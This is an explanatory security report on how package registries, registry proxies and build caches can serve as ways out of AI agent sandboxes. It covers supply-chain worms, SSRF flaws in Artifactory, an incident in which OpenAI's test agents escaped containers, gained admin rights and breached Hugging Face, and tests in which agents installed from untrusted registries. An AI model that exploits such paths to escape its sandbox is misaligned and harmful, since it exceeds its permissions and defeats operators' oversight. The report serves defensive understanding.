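# Package registries, mirrors and build caches as ways out of AI agent sandboxes

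## How coding agents get software packages, and what a sandbox blocks

A coding agent is an AI model that writes and runs code, installs software and uses tools over many steps. Since nobody reads every command before it runs, operators usually put the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code inside it can read, change and contact. They commonly control egress, the network traffic leaving the sandbox, with an allowlist, which permits traffic to listed destinations and blocks the rest.

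Software packages are a common reason for adding an entry to that list. A package is a bundle of code published for others to reuse, and most modern programs depend on many of them. Operators therefore tend to allow access to a package registry, the service where developers publish and download packages, or to an internal server that stands in for one. Hostile code can enter and data can leave through that connection. OpenAI has disclosed that in July 2026, agents in its cybersecurity tests reached the internet through their package server and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

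### Why operators leave the path open

Suppose an agent is fixing a bug in a Python web application. To check the fix, it must run the application's tests, which stop if a package is missing. The operator can install the known dependencies beforehand, which may be enough for a fixed task. But agents also upgrade libraries, add new ones and work on projects the operator has never seen. Some of those jobs are impossible in a fully closed sandbox.

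Asking a person to approve each step works poorly. *Package Manager Sandboxing* (Nesbitt, 2026), a survey by a maintainer of the Homebrew package manager, cites Anthropic's report that users approve about 93% of permission prompts. The makers of the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor have turned instead to sandboxes built from operating-system features. Packages remain a weak point inside these sandboxes. Nesbitt writes that an agent that installs dependencies for its user "multiplies both the install rate and the blast radius" of a bad package.

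Companies also have ordinary reasons to route installations through an internal server. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Package index mirrors and caches* mentions faster installation, offline work, corporate firewalls and unreliable connections. Most companies that run agents already had such servers for their human developers.

### One installation, from name to stored copy

This example uses Python with a direct connection to the public registry. When the agent issues an install command, pip runs inside the sandbox. pip is Python's standard package manager, a program that finds, fetches and installs packages. It puts the package's name into a standard form and requests the page for that name from pypi.org, which hosts the Python Package Index (PyPI) and is the only machine the sandbox has contacted so far.

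The reply is an index page listing the project's files. Each entry gives a download address and normally a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. PyPI's *Index API* documents that its download addresses point to a second host, files.pythonhosted.org. If an operator permits only pypi.org, the lookup will succeed but the download will fail. The general standard for Python indexes, the Python Packaging User Guide's *Simple repository API*, allows files to be hosted anywhere, so other indexes may point to different hosts.

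Most packages depend on others. pip repeats the lookup for each dependency and chooses a set of compatible versions. Many package managers write the result to a lockfile, which records the exact version, and usually the hash, of every dependency. Yarn, a JavaScript package manager, loads the lockfile first on the next installation and looks up only what is missing from it.

Choosing which package versions to install can involve network access and running third-party code, though in theory it requires only calculation. *The Stages of Package Installation* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that for most of pip's history, the only reliable way to learn a source package's dependencies was to download it and run its setup program. pip could run dozens of these programs from versions it then rejected. Newer package formats list dependencies as plain data, but some projects still publish only source code,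 and for those pip can still run setup programs without warning.

Next pip downloads the chosen archives from files.pythonhosted.org and checks their hashes inside the sandbox. The value of this check depends on where the expected hashes came from. According to pip's *Secure installs* guide, a hash from the index protects against a corrupted download but is "not a useful guard against tampering", because it comes from the remote side. In pip's stricter hash-checking mode, the expected hashes come from a local file, and every dependency must have one. A match proves that the archive is the same one whose hash was recorded, but an archive that was already malicious at that point still passes.

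pip then unpacks the archive. Some packages need compiling at this point, and some bring an install script: code that a package runs on the user's machine during its own installation. Such code can contact whatever the sandbox can reach. Nesbitt describes how a great many packages on npm, the main JavaScript registry, use their scripts to download a ready-made binary from GitHub. The lockfile contains no record of that address, and the package manager has no checksum for the file. In a sandbox that permits only the registry, these installations fail, which gives the operator a reason to permit GitHub as well.

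The npm package manager long ran these scripts by default for every direct and indirect dependency, although Nesbitt (2026), in *npm's Defaults Are Bad*, estimates that a "vanishingly small number" of packages need them. Two rival tools, pnpm and Bun, switched them off first. npm followed in July 2026 with version 12, which by default runs a dependency's scripts only if the project has allowed them (GitHub, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*, 2026). GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) notes that npm also used to start a compilation automatically for certain packages with no script of their own, and that version 12 blocks this too. pip users can get part of the same protection by accepting only prebuilt packages, not source packages. These settings apply only during installation, so the package's ordinary code still runs when the agent's program loads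 it.

pip keeps copies of packages on the local disk, so repeat installations need little or no downloading. If the operator deletes the sandbox after every task, those copies are deleted too, and each new run has to download the same files again. This gives operators a practical reason to keep a shared store outside the sandbox.

With an internal package server in place, pip instead sends both the lookup and the download request to that server. If the server lacks the file, it fetches it from the public registry, keeps a copy and passes it on. It answers the next request for the same package from its cache, according to JFrog's *How Remote Repositories Work*. The sandbox now contacts a single internal machine, but that machine still makes requests to the internet, and any install script still runs inside the sandbox.

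### Registries, mirrors, registry proxies and build caches

People use the names for these services loosely, but the differences between the services matter for security. A mirror is a copy of all or part of a registry on another server, and someone decides in advance what to copy. A registry proxy is an internal server that fetches packages from outside registries on request and stores copies. It starts empty, and its users' requests determine what it stores.

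The terms "mirror" and "proxy" are easily confused. OpenAI lists its installation of Artifactory, a widely used package server from JFrog, among its "internal package mirrors". But JFrog's *Remote Repositories* documentation states that a remote repository acts "as a proxy, not as a mirror", because it fetches nothing until a client asks. An operator can disconnect a mirror once the copying is finished, whereas a proxy normally needs a connection to the outside. Artifactory also has an offline setting under which it serves only the copies it already holds.

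Cost leads operators to choose caching proxies over full mirrors. In the online discussion of *PEP 833*, a proposal about the format of Python's package index, one administrator of shared test machines said their team had replaced a complete mirror of PyPI with a simple caching proxy because AI projects had begun to upload very large files every night and the storage became too expensive.

A single server can combine several roles. JFrog's *Repository Management* distinguishes local repositories, to which users upload their own packages, from remote repositories, which are the caching proxies. A virtual repository presents any number of both as one collection. Users cannot upload directly into a remote repository, but the same Artifactory server may well have a local one that accepts files. Google Cloud's package service offers a comparable range, including a preview mode that forwards every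 request to the outside source and stores nothing. What an agent can do with a package server it can reach therefore depends on which repositories the server offers and what the agent's credentials permit there.

A build cache stores the results of earlier downloads or builds so that later builds can reuse them and save time. The build tool Bazel has a shared cache made up of a store of output files, indexed by the hashes of their contents, and an action cache, which links each build step to its result. A client can check a file against its hash, but this does not show that the build step actually produced the file, so anyone who can write to the action cache has to be trusted. Bazel's *Remote Caching* page presents reusing another user's outputs as the purpose of the system. Bazel lets operators give some clients read-only access. GitHub introduced a similar restriction for its own build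 service in June 2026. According to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), certain runs triggered by untrusted events can still load from the cache but can no longer save to it.

| Service | Who can add or change content | Contact with the internet |
|---|---|---|
| Public registry | Anyone with an account, for their own packages | Sits on the internet |
| Mirror | The operator, through a copying job | Only while copying |
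| Registry proxy | No direct uploads, but a user's request can bring in a new file | Whenever a user requests something not yet stored |
| Build cache | Every build with write access | Not needed to serve stored results |

These are the usual arrangements. A configuration error, a generous credential or a flaw in the server's software can change any of the entries.

### Where a sandbox can restrict traffic

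The strictest rule is to block all network access, which suits some stages of an installation better than others. Nesbitt points out that, in a clean design, only the index lookup and the download need a connection, and neither has to run anything from a package. A few package managers already work this way. Since 2018, the OCaml package manager opam has downloaded files first and then, on Linux and macOS, run each package's build and install commands without network access. Nesbitt reports that Homebrew began moving to the same split with version 7.0.0 in September 2026.

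If some traffic has to pass, a firewall can permit specific IP addresses. This works well for an internal server with a fixed address, but it is clumsy for public registries, because they use content delivery networks that serve many unrelated sites from the same addresses. A filter can instead permit host names, such as the two that PyPI needs. Host name rules are easier to maintain, but they don't restrict what the sandbox can do at a permitted host, so they allow uploads as well as downloads if the host accepts both.

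The most precise filters control individual requests. They can allow package downloads and block everything else, and can limit downloads to particular projects or versions. To do this, a filter must be able to read the requests. Because web traffic is normally encrypted, the filter must either decrypt the connection or be the server the sandbox connects to.

These rules apply to traffic that the sandbox itself sends. When a registry proxy makes a request for an agent, the traffic comes from the proxy, so the proxy's network rules apply instead. A sandbox that is allowed to contact only one internal address may therefore have indirect access, meaning it can reach a forbidden destination through a permitted service.

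### Four questions for every permitted path

A list of permitted destinations is a poor guide to what an agent can do with them. Four questions give a better one.

1. **Can hostile code come in?** Any path that delivers packages delivers code written by strangers. A mirror copies a malicious package as faithfully as a good one. Lockfiles with hashes narrow the opening to files that the project has accepted before.
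2. **Can the service relay requests elsewhere?** A disconnected mirror cannot. A registry proxy does so by design, though it should contact only the registries that its operator has configured. Server-side request forgery, a flaw that lets a client make a server send requests the client could not send itself, can remove that limit.
3. **Can separate users exchange or alter stored content?** Two sandboxes with no connection between them can still communicate if both can write to the same server. If one can change what another will later install, it may also be able to run code there.
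4. **Can data leave?** Uploading to a public registry is the plain case. Requests also carry information outwards, if only the name of the thing requested, so a path that permits nothing but downloads is narrower without being sealed.

The answers are independent. A build cache with no internet connection does well on the second question but may do badly on the third. A direct, download-only connection to PyPI gives agents no shared place to write to, but it lets them download anything anyone has published there.

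### OpenAI's research containers before July 2026

OpenAI describes a fairly typical arrangement in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident. Its "container-as-a-service" system started a separate container, a lightweight isolated environment, for each run of a model in training or evaluation. The agent in the container had a command line, Python, a browser and the means to install packages. OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container, and the rules varied with the task. It intended some workloads to run without internet or tools, while others got limited browsing or package access.

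OpenAI designed the containers to get packages from internal servers, including Artifactory, instead of contacting public registries directly. OpenAI says it did this to reduce direct external access and improve reliability. Some workloads could also use WebCache, an internal service that supplied web content under centrally enforced controls. These were the two permitted routes out of the containers, and an agent might have both, one or neither.

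The arrangement let outside code in because agents needed to install packages. Artifactory could fetch from the internet although the containers could not, so the boundary depended on Artifactory fetching only what it should. WebCache's main function was to relay requests. Many workloads shared an Artifactory credential that OpenAI had issued so that agents could fetch packages. The same credential let them leave files for one another, which required no software flaw. Data could also leave through WebCache, which turned out to carry writes as well as reads. In May 2026, agents used it to create a repository on Hugging Face.

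OpenAI says it had meant these controls to address unauthorized outbound traffic, the use of prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into what a model did on the network. That list covers the second and fourth questions reasonably well, but it does not mention agents in separate containers exchanging material through the package server.

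## Malicious packages that enter through an approved registry

Malicious code can enter a sandbox through an approved registry even when every network rule works as intended. An operator who allowlists PyPI or npm approves only a host name. Churilov (2026) points out in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that anyone with an email address can publish on either registry and that neither reviews first-time uploads. GitHub, which runs npm, counts over 30,000 packages published to the registry each day and finds malicious code in hundreds of them.

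The approval also covers dependencies the agent never requested. The average npm package relies on 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, according to a 2019 study that Bagmar and Saraf (2026) cite in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*. Any of those maintainers, or anyone who steals one of their accounts, can publish a new version.

### What an install script can do inside a sandbox

An install script gives an attacker the earliest chance to run code. On npm, it runs with the user's full privileges before any program has called the package. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that only 2.2% of npm packages declare an install script. Malicious packages run code during installation far more often. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), which describes a detector for PyPI malware, reports that 94.4% of the malicious packages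 it found attacked at install time and another 4.2% attacked when a program imported them.

In a sandbox, an install script normally has the same access as the agent's own commands. It can read the project and the environment variables, where operators often keep credentials. Microsoft describes an npm worm of August 2026 that searched files, shell histories, environment variables and the memory of build machines for access keys. The worm then used those keys to log in to cloud services and collect more secrets.

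A sandbox can prevent much of this. A script cannot steal cloud credentials from a container that has none, and it cannot send data to an attacker's server if the sandbox permits only the registry. Each exception weakens that protection. The script can publish packages if the container holds a publishing token and the registry accepts uploads, and it can store data on GitHub if it has a login and network access to the site. The attacks of 2025 and 2026 used both package registries and GitHub, and ran mostly on developers' computers and build machines.

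### What researchers have counted

Early research had few cases to work with. In *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, Ohm, Plate and colleagues (2020) gathered by hand 174 malicious packages that attackers had used in real attacks between November 2015 and November 2019. The packages came from npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the Ruby registry. They arranged the attackers' techniques in two attack trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into the possible ways of reaching it. One covers getting malicious code into a victim's dependencies, and the other covers getting that code to run.

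In *Taxonomy of Attacks on Open-Source Software Supply Chains*, Ladisa, Plate and colleagues (2022) classified attacks at every stage from the first code contribution to the finished download. According to Bagmar and Saraf, they identified 107 ways to attack and checked them against 94 real incidents. They also surveyed 17 experts and 134 software developers, who judged the taxonomy correct and understandable. *Journey to the Center of Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Ladisa, 2023) presents a later version, which covers 117 attack vectors and 33 safeguards. Many of these attacks begin before anyone uploads a package, so an honest publisher can release malicious code.

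Recent datasets are much larger. Guo and colleagues assembled 6,420 malicious versions of 4,286 npm packages to test detection tools. On PyPI, the detector in *Cutting the Gordian Knot* found 219 malicious packages during three months in which 8,249 new packages appeared. PyPI's maintainers confirmed and removed all 219, but by then the packages had 39,420 downloads. Mirrors and security scanners also download packages, so this is not a count of victims.

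### Lookalike names, stolen accounts and invented packages

In typosquatting, an attacker publishes a package under a name that resembles a popular one, so that someone who mistypes the popular name installs the attacker's package instead. Bagmar and Saraf cite a 2016 experiment by Nikolai Tschacher, who recorded 45,334 installations of such packages in two weeks across three package managers. In March 2024, PyPI temporarily stopped accepting new packages after attackers uploaded lookalikes in bulk, according to *CHASE* (2026), a paper on detecting PyPI malware.

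Dependency confusion works even when the user types the package name correctly. Many companies give internal packages names that do not exist on the public registry. An outsider can publish a package there under one of those names with a higher version number, and a package manager that searches both the internal and the public source may prefer the outsider's package. The security researcher Alex Birsan demonstrated this in 2021 by getting code into Apple, Microsoft and other companies. In December 2022 an attacker used the same weakness against PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and stole access keys and environment variables from people who ran the standard installation command. An internal package server does not prevent this if it merges internal and public packages into one collection, so the operator also has to make sure that internal names resolve only to the internal source.

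An attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish a malicious version of a package that already has a history and users. Those users receive it as an ordinary update, so the attack requires neither a lookalike name nor a mistake on their part. In 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models. According to Bagmar and Saraf, these versions were downloaded more than 119,000 times in under three hours.

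Language models have given attackers another way in, because they sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. An attacker can register such a name and wait for someone to follow the recommendation, which security researchers call slopsquatting. Spracklen and colleagues (2025) generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. The overall figure was 19.7% (*PackMonitor*, 2026), and the models invented 205,474 different names.

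Churilov repeated the experiment with five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and checked the names against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions were invented. DeepSeek, the one open model, did about as well as the commercial ones, but small open models still do badly. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% for Python across eight models, some of them very small. Letting the models retrieve information about packages reduced the rate to 11.5%.

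All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several AI companies' models. Within about six months, people had registered only 25 of 2,282 invented names. One of those packages was confirmed to carry malware. Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 others, which may be harmless, since researchers also register names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 other names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

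These rates come from models that answer a question once, without looking anything up, whereas a coding agent can search the registry and read the project's files. In a small control test by Bagmar and Saraf, a project used a common library without naming its package in the documentation, and all seven models worked out the correct name in every run. So the published rates probably overstate how often a capable agent would install an invented package.

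### s1ngularity and Shai-Hulud

On August 26, 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a tool for managing and building large code projects. They had exploited a flaw in one of the project's automated GitHub workflows to steal its npm publishing token. The malicious versions were available for four hours according to the project's own account (Strumpflohner, *S1ngularity*), or just over five according to Kurmi (2025, *s1ngularity*). Nx had about 6 million installs a week at the time.

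The malicious versions ran an install script that searched the computer for passwords, keys and other sensitive data. It also tried to get AI tools already on the machine, such as Claude and Gemini, to help. Wiz's *s1ngularity* reports that this worked in hundreds of cases, although the AI providers' safeguards sometimes stopped it. The script then used the victim's GitHub login to upload the results to a public GitHub repository. An allowlist that included GitHub would not have stopped that upload.

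The damage continued after the packages were removed. *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, by the security company Wiz, reports that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the repositories that exposed them. The attackers used stolen credentials to enter at least 480 accounts and make over 6,700 private repositories public. Across all phases, the attack affected more than 2,000 accounts and 7,200 repositories, according to SC Media's *Massive toll of Nx npm supply chain attack examined*.

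On September 15, 2025, a few weeks after the Nx compromise, the security company Socket disclosed Shai-Hulud, a worm that could copy itself from one victim to the next. It searched each infected machine for GitHub tokens and cloud keys, then logged in to npm as the developer and published infected versions of that developer's other packages. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, reports that over 500 packages were compromised. The worm sent stolen credentials to a server the attacker controlled and uploaded them to public GitHub repositories named after itself.

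The compromised packages included some from the security company CrowdStrike, as the CERT Coordination Center's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025) notes. A week after the disclosure, GitHub said it had removed more than 500 packages, according to Decipher's *GitHub aims to improve npm security after malware campaigns* (2025).

A second version followed in November 2025. It reached 796 packages with more than 20 million combined weekly downloads, according to Datadog figures in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). If it could neither spread nor send data out, it destroyed files in the user's home directory. A sandbox that blocked both routes could therefore have triggered the deletion, so it is important to keep nothing irreplaceable inside. Datadog's analysis does not show how often the deletion happened.

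### The worms of 2026

These attacks have continued throughout 2026. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) groups several of the year's campaigns under one pattern, in which a poisoned package steals publishing credentials and uses them to poison more packages.

The largest of them, ChainDrop, became public in early August 2026. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that it hit packages with over two billion monthly installs. Microsoft traces the first infections to stolen maintainer credentials and counts more than 400 compromised packages. The security company Aikido counts over 1,300, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*.

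ChainDrop ran from an install script and sent encrypted data to a server the attacker controlled. Some of its server addresses resembled those of package services, so someone skimming a network log could have mistaken them for a mirror's. A strict list of allowed host names would have blocked them. If the server was unreachable, however, the worm created a public GitHub repository and put the data there.

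The worm also added files to the project settings that Claude and the code editor Visual Studio Code read. A developer who later opened an infected project with either tool could restart the malware without installing any package. An infected repository can therefore carry the malware out of the environment where the package was installed.

Some worms have also defeated checks of a package's provenance, a signed record of which automated build published it. These checks helped in the Nx case, where maintainers noticed that the malicious versions lacked provenance, although npm still installed them. But provenance doesn't show whether an attacker controls the build, so ChainDrop could get valid provenance for its packages by publishing through a project's legitimate build process. On August 28, a related attack produced ten malicious versions of one JavaScript tool, all with valid provenance,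 according to Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026).

GitHub has made account theft harder to exploit. Since June 2026, an important npm account becomes read-only for 72 hours after its owner changes the email address or uses a recovery code. Maintainers can also require a person to approve each new version before npm releases it. Microsoft advises users to upgrade to npm 12, which stopped running unapproved install scripts by default a few weeks before ChainDrop appeared.

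### What registry scanning catches and misses

npm scans every version for malware, and a person confirms each detection before GitHub acts on it. GitHub explains that even a 1% rate of false alarms would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. The registry therefore cannot simply block everything that looks suspicious, and users can install a malicious package before its removal.

The best scanners recognize most known malware. Guo and colleagues ran 11 detection tools on their 6,420 malicious versions and on 7,288 popular, harmless packages. They compared the tools by F1 score, which combines the share of malware a tool finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. IntelGuard, which has a language model compare packages with reports on earlier attacks, scored 95.98%. GuardDog, which uses fixed rules and traces how data moves through the code, scored 93.32%. The weakest tool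 found 44% of the malware.

Malicious packages are hard to detect because harmless and malicious programs use the same functions. A command that starts another program can launch a build tool or open a back door, and the code may look the same in both cases. Tools that analyze only code could not detect about 21% of the malware, because the attack was elsewhere, such as in the package's description file. The average detection rate also fell to just over half for malware that checked its surroundings or resisted analysis.

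Only about a fifth of the malicious packages used any evasion technique, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the lack of mandatory scanning before publication. If registries required scanning, attackers would have more reason to hide their code, and the tools might score lower than they do now. The scores may also overstate GuardDog's performance, because the researchers used it and one other tested tool to find the suspicious code that their human experts then judged.

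Registries have also missed some simple cases. A package that stole Amazon cloud credentials stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 and was downloaded 37,100 times, according to *CHASE*. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud back?* that four npm releases containing an already documented version of Shai-Hulud got past npm's scanning in September 2026.

Copies of a malicious package can remain on mirrors and internal servers after the public registry removes it. Guo and colleagues recovered 4,547 malicious versions from mirrors after npm had deleted them. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* reports over 4,500 malicious packages on PyPI mirrors, with more than 1,000 on each of four large Chinese mirrors but only a few on two others. After Shai-Hulud, CISA told organizations to search their internal package servers for stored copies. When the public registry removes a package, an operator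 with a mirror or registry proxy has to delete it there too.

### Setup instructions that mislead coding agents

Bagmar and Saraf tested whether coding agents notice when a project's own files point to the wrong package. They wrote small Python projects with working code and put a trap in each, for example in the README file that explains how to install it. They then asked the agents, without giving any security advice, to read the files, install the dependencies and check that the program loaded.

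The tests ran in June 2026 and covered seven models and four harnesses (Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and Cursor) in nine configurations. A harness is the program that runs a model and carries out its commands. The tests used twelve scenarios, one of them in two versions. An agent passed only if it avoided or reported the trap before installing anything, because the malicious code may already have run by the time of a later warning.

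The table adds up the results of all nine configurations for most of the traps.

| Trap | Runs in which the agent caught it | Configurations that always caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling in the README | 268 of 270 | 7 of 9 |
| Misspelling in the project's dependency file | 270 of 270 | 9 of 9 |
| Plausible variant of a name, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 | 3 of 9 |
| Dependency confusion through an additional registry | 55 of 90 | 5 of 9 |
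| Untrusted registry on the same machine | 17 of 90 | 1 of 9 |
| Untrusted registry on the internet | 30 of 90 | 3 of 9 |
| Untrusted registry listed inside the requirements file | 25 of 90 | 1 of 9 |
| Version with a known vulnerability | 0 of 270 | 0 of 9 |
| Installation advice in an error message | 90 of 90 | 9 of 9 |

The agents were good at spotting wrong names but often missed wrong sources. When the README pointed to an untrusted registry on the same machine, they installed the package in 73 of 90 runs. With a registry on the internet, they did so in 60 of 90. The local case is less clear-cut because developers run local registries for legitimate reasons. In a smaller test with npm and Cargo, Rust's package manager, most models again installed packages from untrusted registries.

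The agents that caught the untrusted local registry inspected the package first. Claude Opus 4.8 downloaded it without installing it, unpacked it and found code that collected secrets. In the runs where Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed, it followed the README and reported that the setup was complete. Opus in Claude Code also caught the registry listed inside the requirements file every time by reading that file line by line, while weaker configurations passed the whole file to pip.

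The harness mattered as much as the model. With the same project files, Opus caught the local registry in all 10 runs in Claude Code but in only 9 of 30 in Copilot CLI. Bagmar and Saraf attribute the difference to Claude Code's pause for approval before a command. Sonnet did better with the internet registry in Copilot CLI, whose built-in instructions put more emphasis on security. It caught every case there but missed every case in Claude Code. Harnesses differ in many ways at once, so the evidence that the choice of harness matters is stronger than the evidence for why it matters.

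Security instructions helped only with the danger they named. A detailed warning about package sources raised the three Codex models' detection of the registry in the requirements file from 0% to 93%, but did not improve their detection of vulnerable versions. When Bagmar and Saraf told Sonnet to check versions, it caught all 10 cases, up from 2.

They also wrote a program that checks names, sources and versions before pip runs. It caught 10 of 11 test scenarios and raised false alarms for 5 of the 1,000 most popular PyPI packages. But they built it for these same scenarios, so it's uncertain how well it would work on others.

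An allowlist would block the internet registry in this experiment whatever the agent decided, but it would not block a vulnerable version or a package with a lookalike name on the approved registry. The experiment also did not include a hijacked release, like those of Nx, which has the correct name and comes from the correct source. Checks on names and sources would let such a release through, and a check against known threats would catch it only after someone had reported it.

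## Registry proxies that fetch from the internet on request

A registry proxy fetches packages over its own connection, so the sandbox's firewall does not control where those requests go. Only the proxy's software and any firewall rules that apply to the proxy can limit them.

The operator normally sets the address of each outside registry, and the client chooses only the package. Server-side request forgery becomes possible when a flaw lets the client also influence the destination. The forged request comes from the proxy's network address, with the proxy's network access and sometimes credentials the proxy holds for outside registries. If the proxy returns the response, the agent can read whatever the proxy can reach. Even if the proxy does not return it, the request can carry information out or trigger an action at the destination.

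Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. A client gets it to use authority that the client itself lacks. The standard example is a compiler on a shared computer that had permission to write to the system's billing file and let users name a file for its debugging output. A user without permission to change the billing file could make the compiler overwrite it by naming it as the output file.

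Like a file name, a web address identifies a resource but doesn't prove that whoever supplied it is allowed to access it. A proxy that fetches any address it can reach will therefore make requests that the firewall would have blocked if they had come from the sandbox.

### A sandbox with no direct internet access

Suppose a company runs a sandbox, a registry proxy and an internal service that holds build secrets. The firewall lets the sandbox contact only the proxy. The proxy can contact the internet, and also the internal service because it is on the same company network as that service.

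| Destination | Directly from the sandbox | Through a proxy that works as intended | Through a proxy with a request-forgery flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configured public registry | No | Yes, for packages | Yes |
| Internal service | No | No | Yes |
| Any other website | No | No | Yes |

The last column shows the worst case, since some flaws let an agent reach fewer destinations. An engineer who tries to open an outside website from the sandbox will see the attempt fail. The sandbox has no direct internet access even while an agent exploits one of these flaws, because the agent still connects only to the proxy.

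A better test includes indirect connections. The engineer lists everything the sandbox can contact, then everything those machines can contact, and so on until the list stops growing. In this example, the list includes the whole internet because the proxy can contact it. If the company limits the proxy to the public registry's hosts, the same flaw no longer gives the agent access to the internal service or other websites.

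OpenAI's test environment had this gap. After the July incident, OpenAI (2026) stated that the environment gave its models no direct internet access and that they got out by exploiting a vulnerability in Artifactory that its maker did not yet know about (a zero-day). OpenAI later concluded in its technical report that blocking direct access is not enough when workloads can exploit shared services that offer "transitive paths" outside.

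Operators often direct a sandbox's traffic to a proxy through environment variables, which programs in the sandbox read to find the proxy. Relying on these variables to contain a model is a mistake, because the model can see and remove them. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, states that "Proxy configuration is connectivity, not containment", so its sandboxes block other outbound traffic at the network level.

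### Why package servers are exposed

Products like Artifactory have more opportunities for request forgery than a program that only copies files from one known server, because they support many package formats. Each format has its own rules for names, versions and download addresses, so these products need separate code to find each kind of file. In July and August 2026, JFrog disclosed request-forgery flaws in Artifactory's handling of Terraform, Ansible, Cargo and CocoaPods repositories, among others. Another flaw involved Pub, Terraform and Docker packages, according to stack.watch's *CVE-2026-65618 Artifactory URL Validation Exposes Internal Services* (2026).

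In many package formats, the registry's index contains the addresses of the files, which may be on another server. PyPI, for example, uses a separate download host. The proxy therefore has to follow addresses it receives from outside, and in some formats the package's publisher supplies part of this information. Configuring a proxy to use one registry doesn't necessarily limit it to one server.

Redirects cause a similar problem. A server can answer a request by pointing to another address, as registries do, for example, to send downloads to a storage provider. If the proxy checks only the original address, a redirect can take it to one that the check would have refused.

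Package servers also keep old endpoints (addresses that accept particular kinds of request) so that older clients still work. OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights on Artifactory through a flaw in an old endpoint for renewing access tokens.

Shared credentials let more agents exploit flaws in a registry proxy. At OpenAI, every workload that held the shared Artifactory credential could have exploited any flaw that required only an ordinary login. Sharing a credential also makes it harder to trace a request to one agent.

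### The Artifactory flaws of July 27, 2026

On July 27, 2026, JFrog published 13 vulnerabilities in Artifactory, eight rated high and five medium. Each has a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The Dutch national cybersecurity center, NCSC-NL, listed their scores on the 0-to-10 scale of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

| What the flaw allows | Number | CVSS score |
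|---|---|---|
| Server-side request forgery | 4 | 6.5 to 6.8 |
| Gaining higher privileges, in most cases administrator rights | 5 | 7.2 to 8.8 |
| Possible code execution through unsafe handling of package data | 1 | 8.8 |
| Writing files outside the intended location | 1 | 8.8 |
| Writing to restricted internal metadata | 1 | 7.1 |
| Reading build secrets from another repository | 1 | 6.5 |

An attacker can exploit all 13 over the network. Twelve require only low privileges, and the other requires high privileges.

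The Terraform and Cargo flaws are closest to the example above. The Cargo flaw let a user with read access to a Cargo remote repository make Artifactory request unintended addresses and return the responses. The Terraform flaw allowed requests to arbitrary destinations and also returned the responses. If the repository permitted anonymous access, an attacker did not need an account, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65924* (2026), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The Ansible flaw worked only under particular access conditions. The remaining request-forgery flaw could expose internal services and cached responses.

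Version 7.161.15 fixed nine of the 13 flaws, and JFrog released corresponding fixes for older release lines. JFrog had fixed the other four in earlier versions, before it published the flaws. It lists no fix for the token-renewal flaw in release lines older than 7.146, so operators on those lines have to move to a newer one. JFrog had already protected its cloud customers, which left companies that host Artifactory themselves, as OpenAI did, to install the fixes.

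Some accounts of the incident mention eight vulnerabilities instead of 13. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, explains that the release notes for 7.161.15 credit eight to OpenAI. NCSC-NL's advisory attributes all 13 to the OpenAI incident, which is probably too broad.

### What a medium score leaves out

All four request-forgery flaws scored below 7.0, the start of the high range, so an administrator who patches in order of severity would have started with the eight high-rated flaws. That order makes sense for most companies, because an attacker with administrator rights can usually do more damage than one who can only make the server fetch web pages. But if an operator relies on the proxy to keep agents off the internet, one request-forgery flaw can be enough to defeat the sandbox.

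The Terraform flaw's score does not account for its effect on a sandbox. NCSC-NL lists the flaw as requiring low privileges, affecting only confidentiality and leaving the "scope" unchanged, which means it does not affect systems beyond the authority of the vulnerable program. If the operator counts the sandbox boundary as such a system and marks the scope as changed, the standard formula raises the score from 6.5 to 7.7.

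The privilege requirement also matters little here, because the operator has already given every agent a login. If the flaw is scored as requiring no privileges, it gets 7.5 with the original scope and 8.6 with the changed scope. Both scores account only for the agent reading information, but an agent that reaches the internet may also change things there, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

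The published CVSS base score describes a flaw in general, and each organization can recalculate it for its own environment. But the recalculated score still covers only one flaw, and an agent can combine several.

Attackers also exploit flaws with medium severity scores. On August 12, JFrog disclosed one that let a logged-in user write data outside the intended Docker cache location. It scored 5.3, and CISA listed it as exploited on August 27, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026).

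### Later flaws and attacks on Artifactory

Version 7.161.15 was soon out of date, as JFrog published 25 more vulnerabilities on August 12 and four on August 25. Two of those four were request-forgery flaws. One, which JFrog rated high, let a user with read access to a version-control repository change where Artifactory fetched content from. The other, which JFrog rated low, involved CocoaPods.

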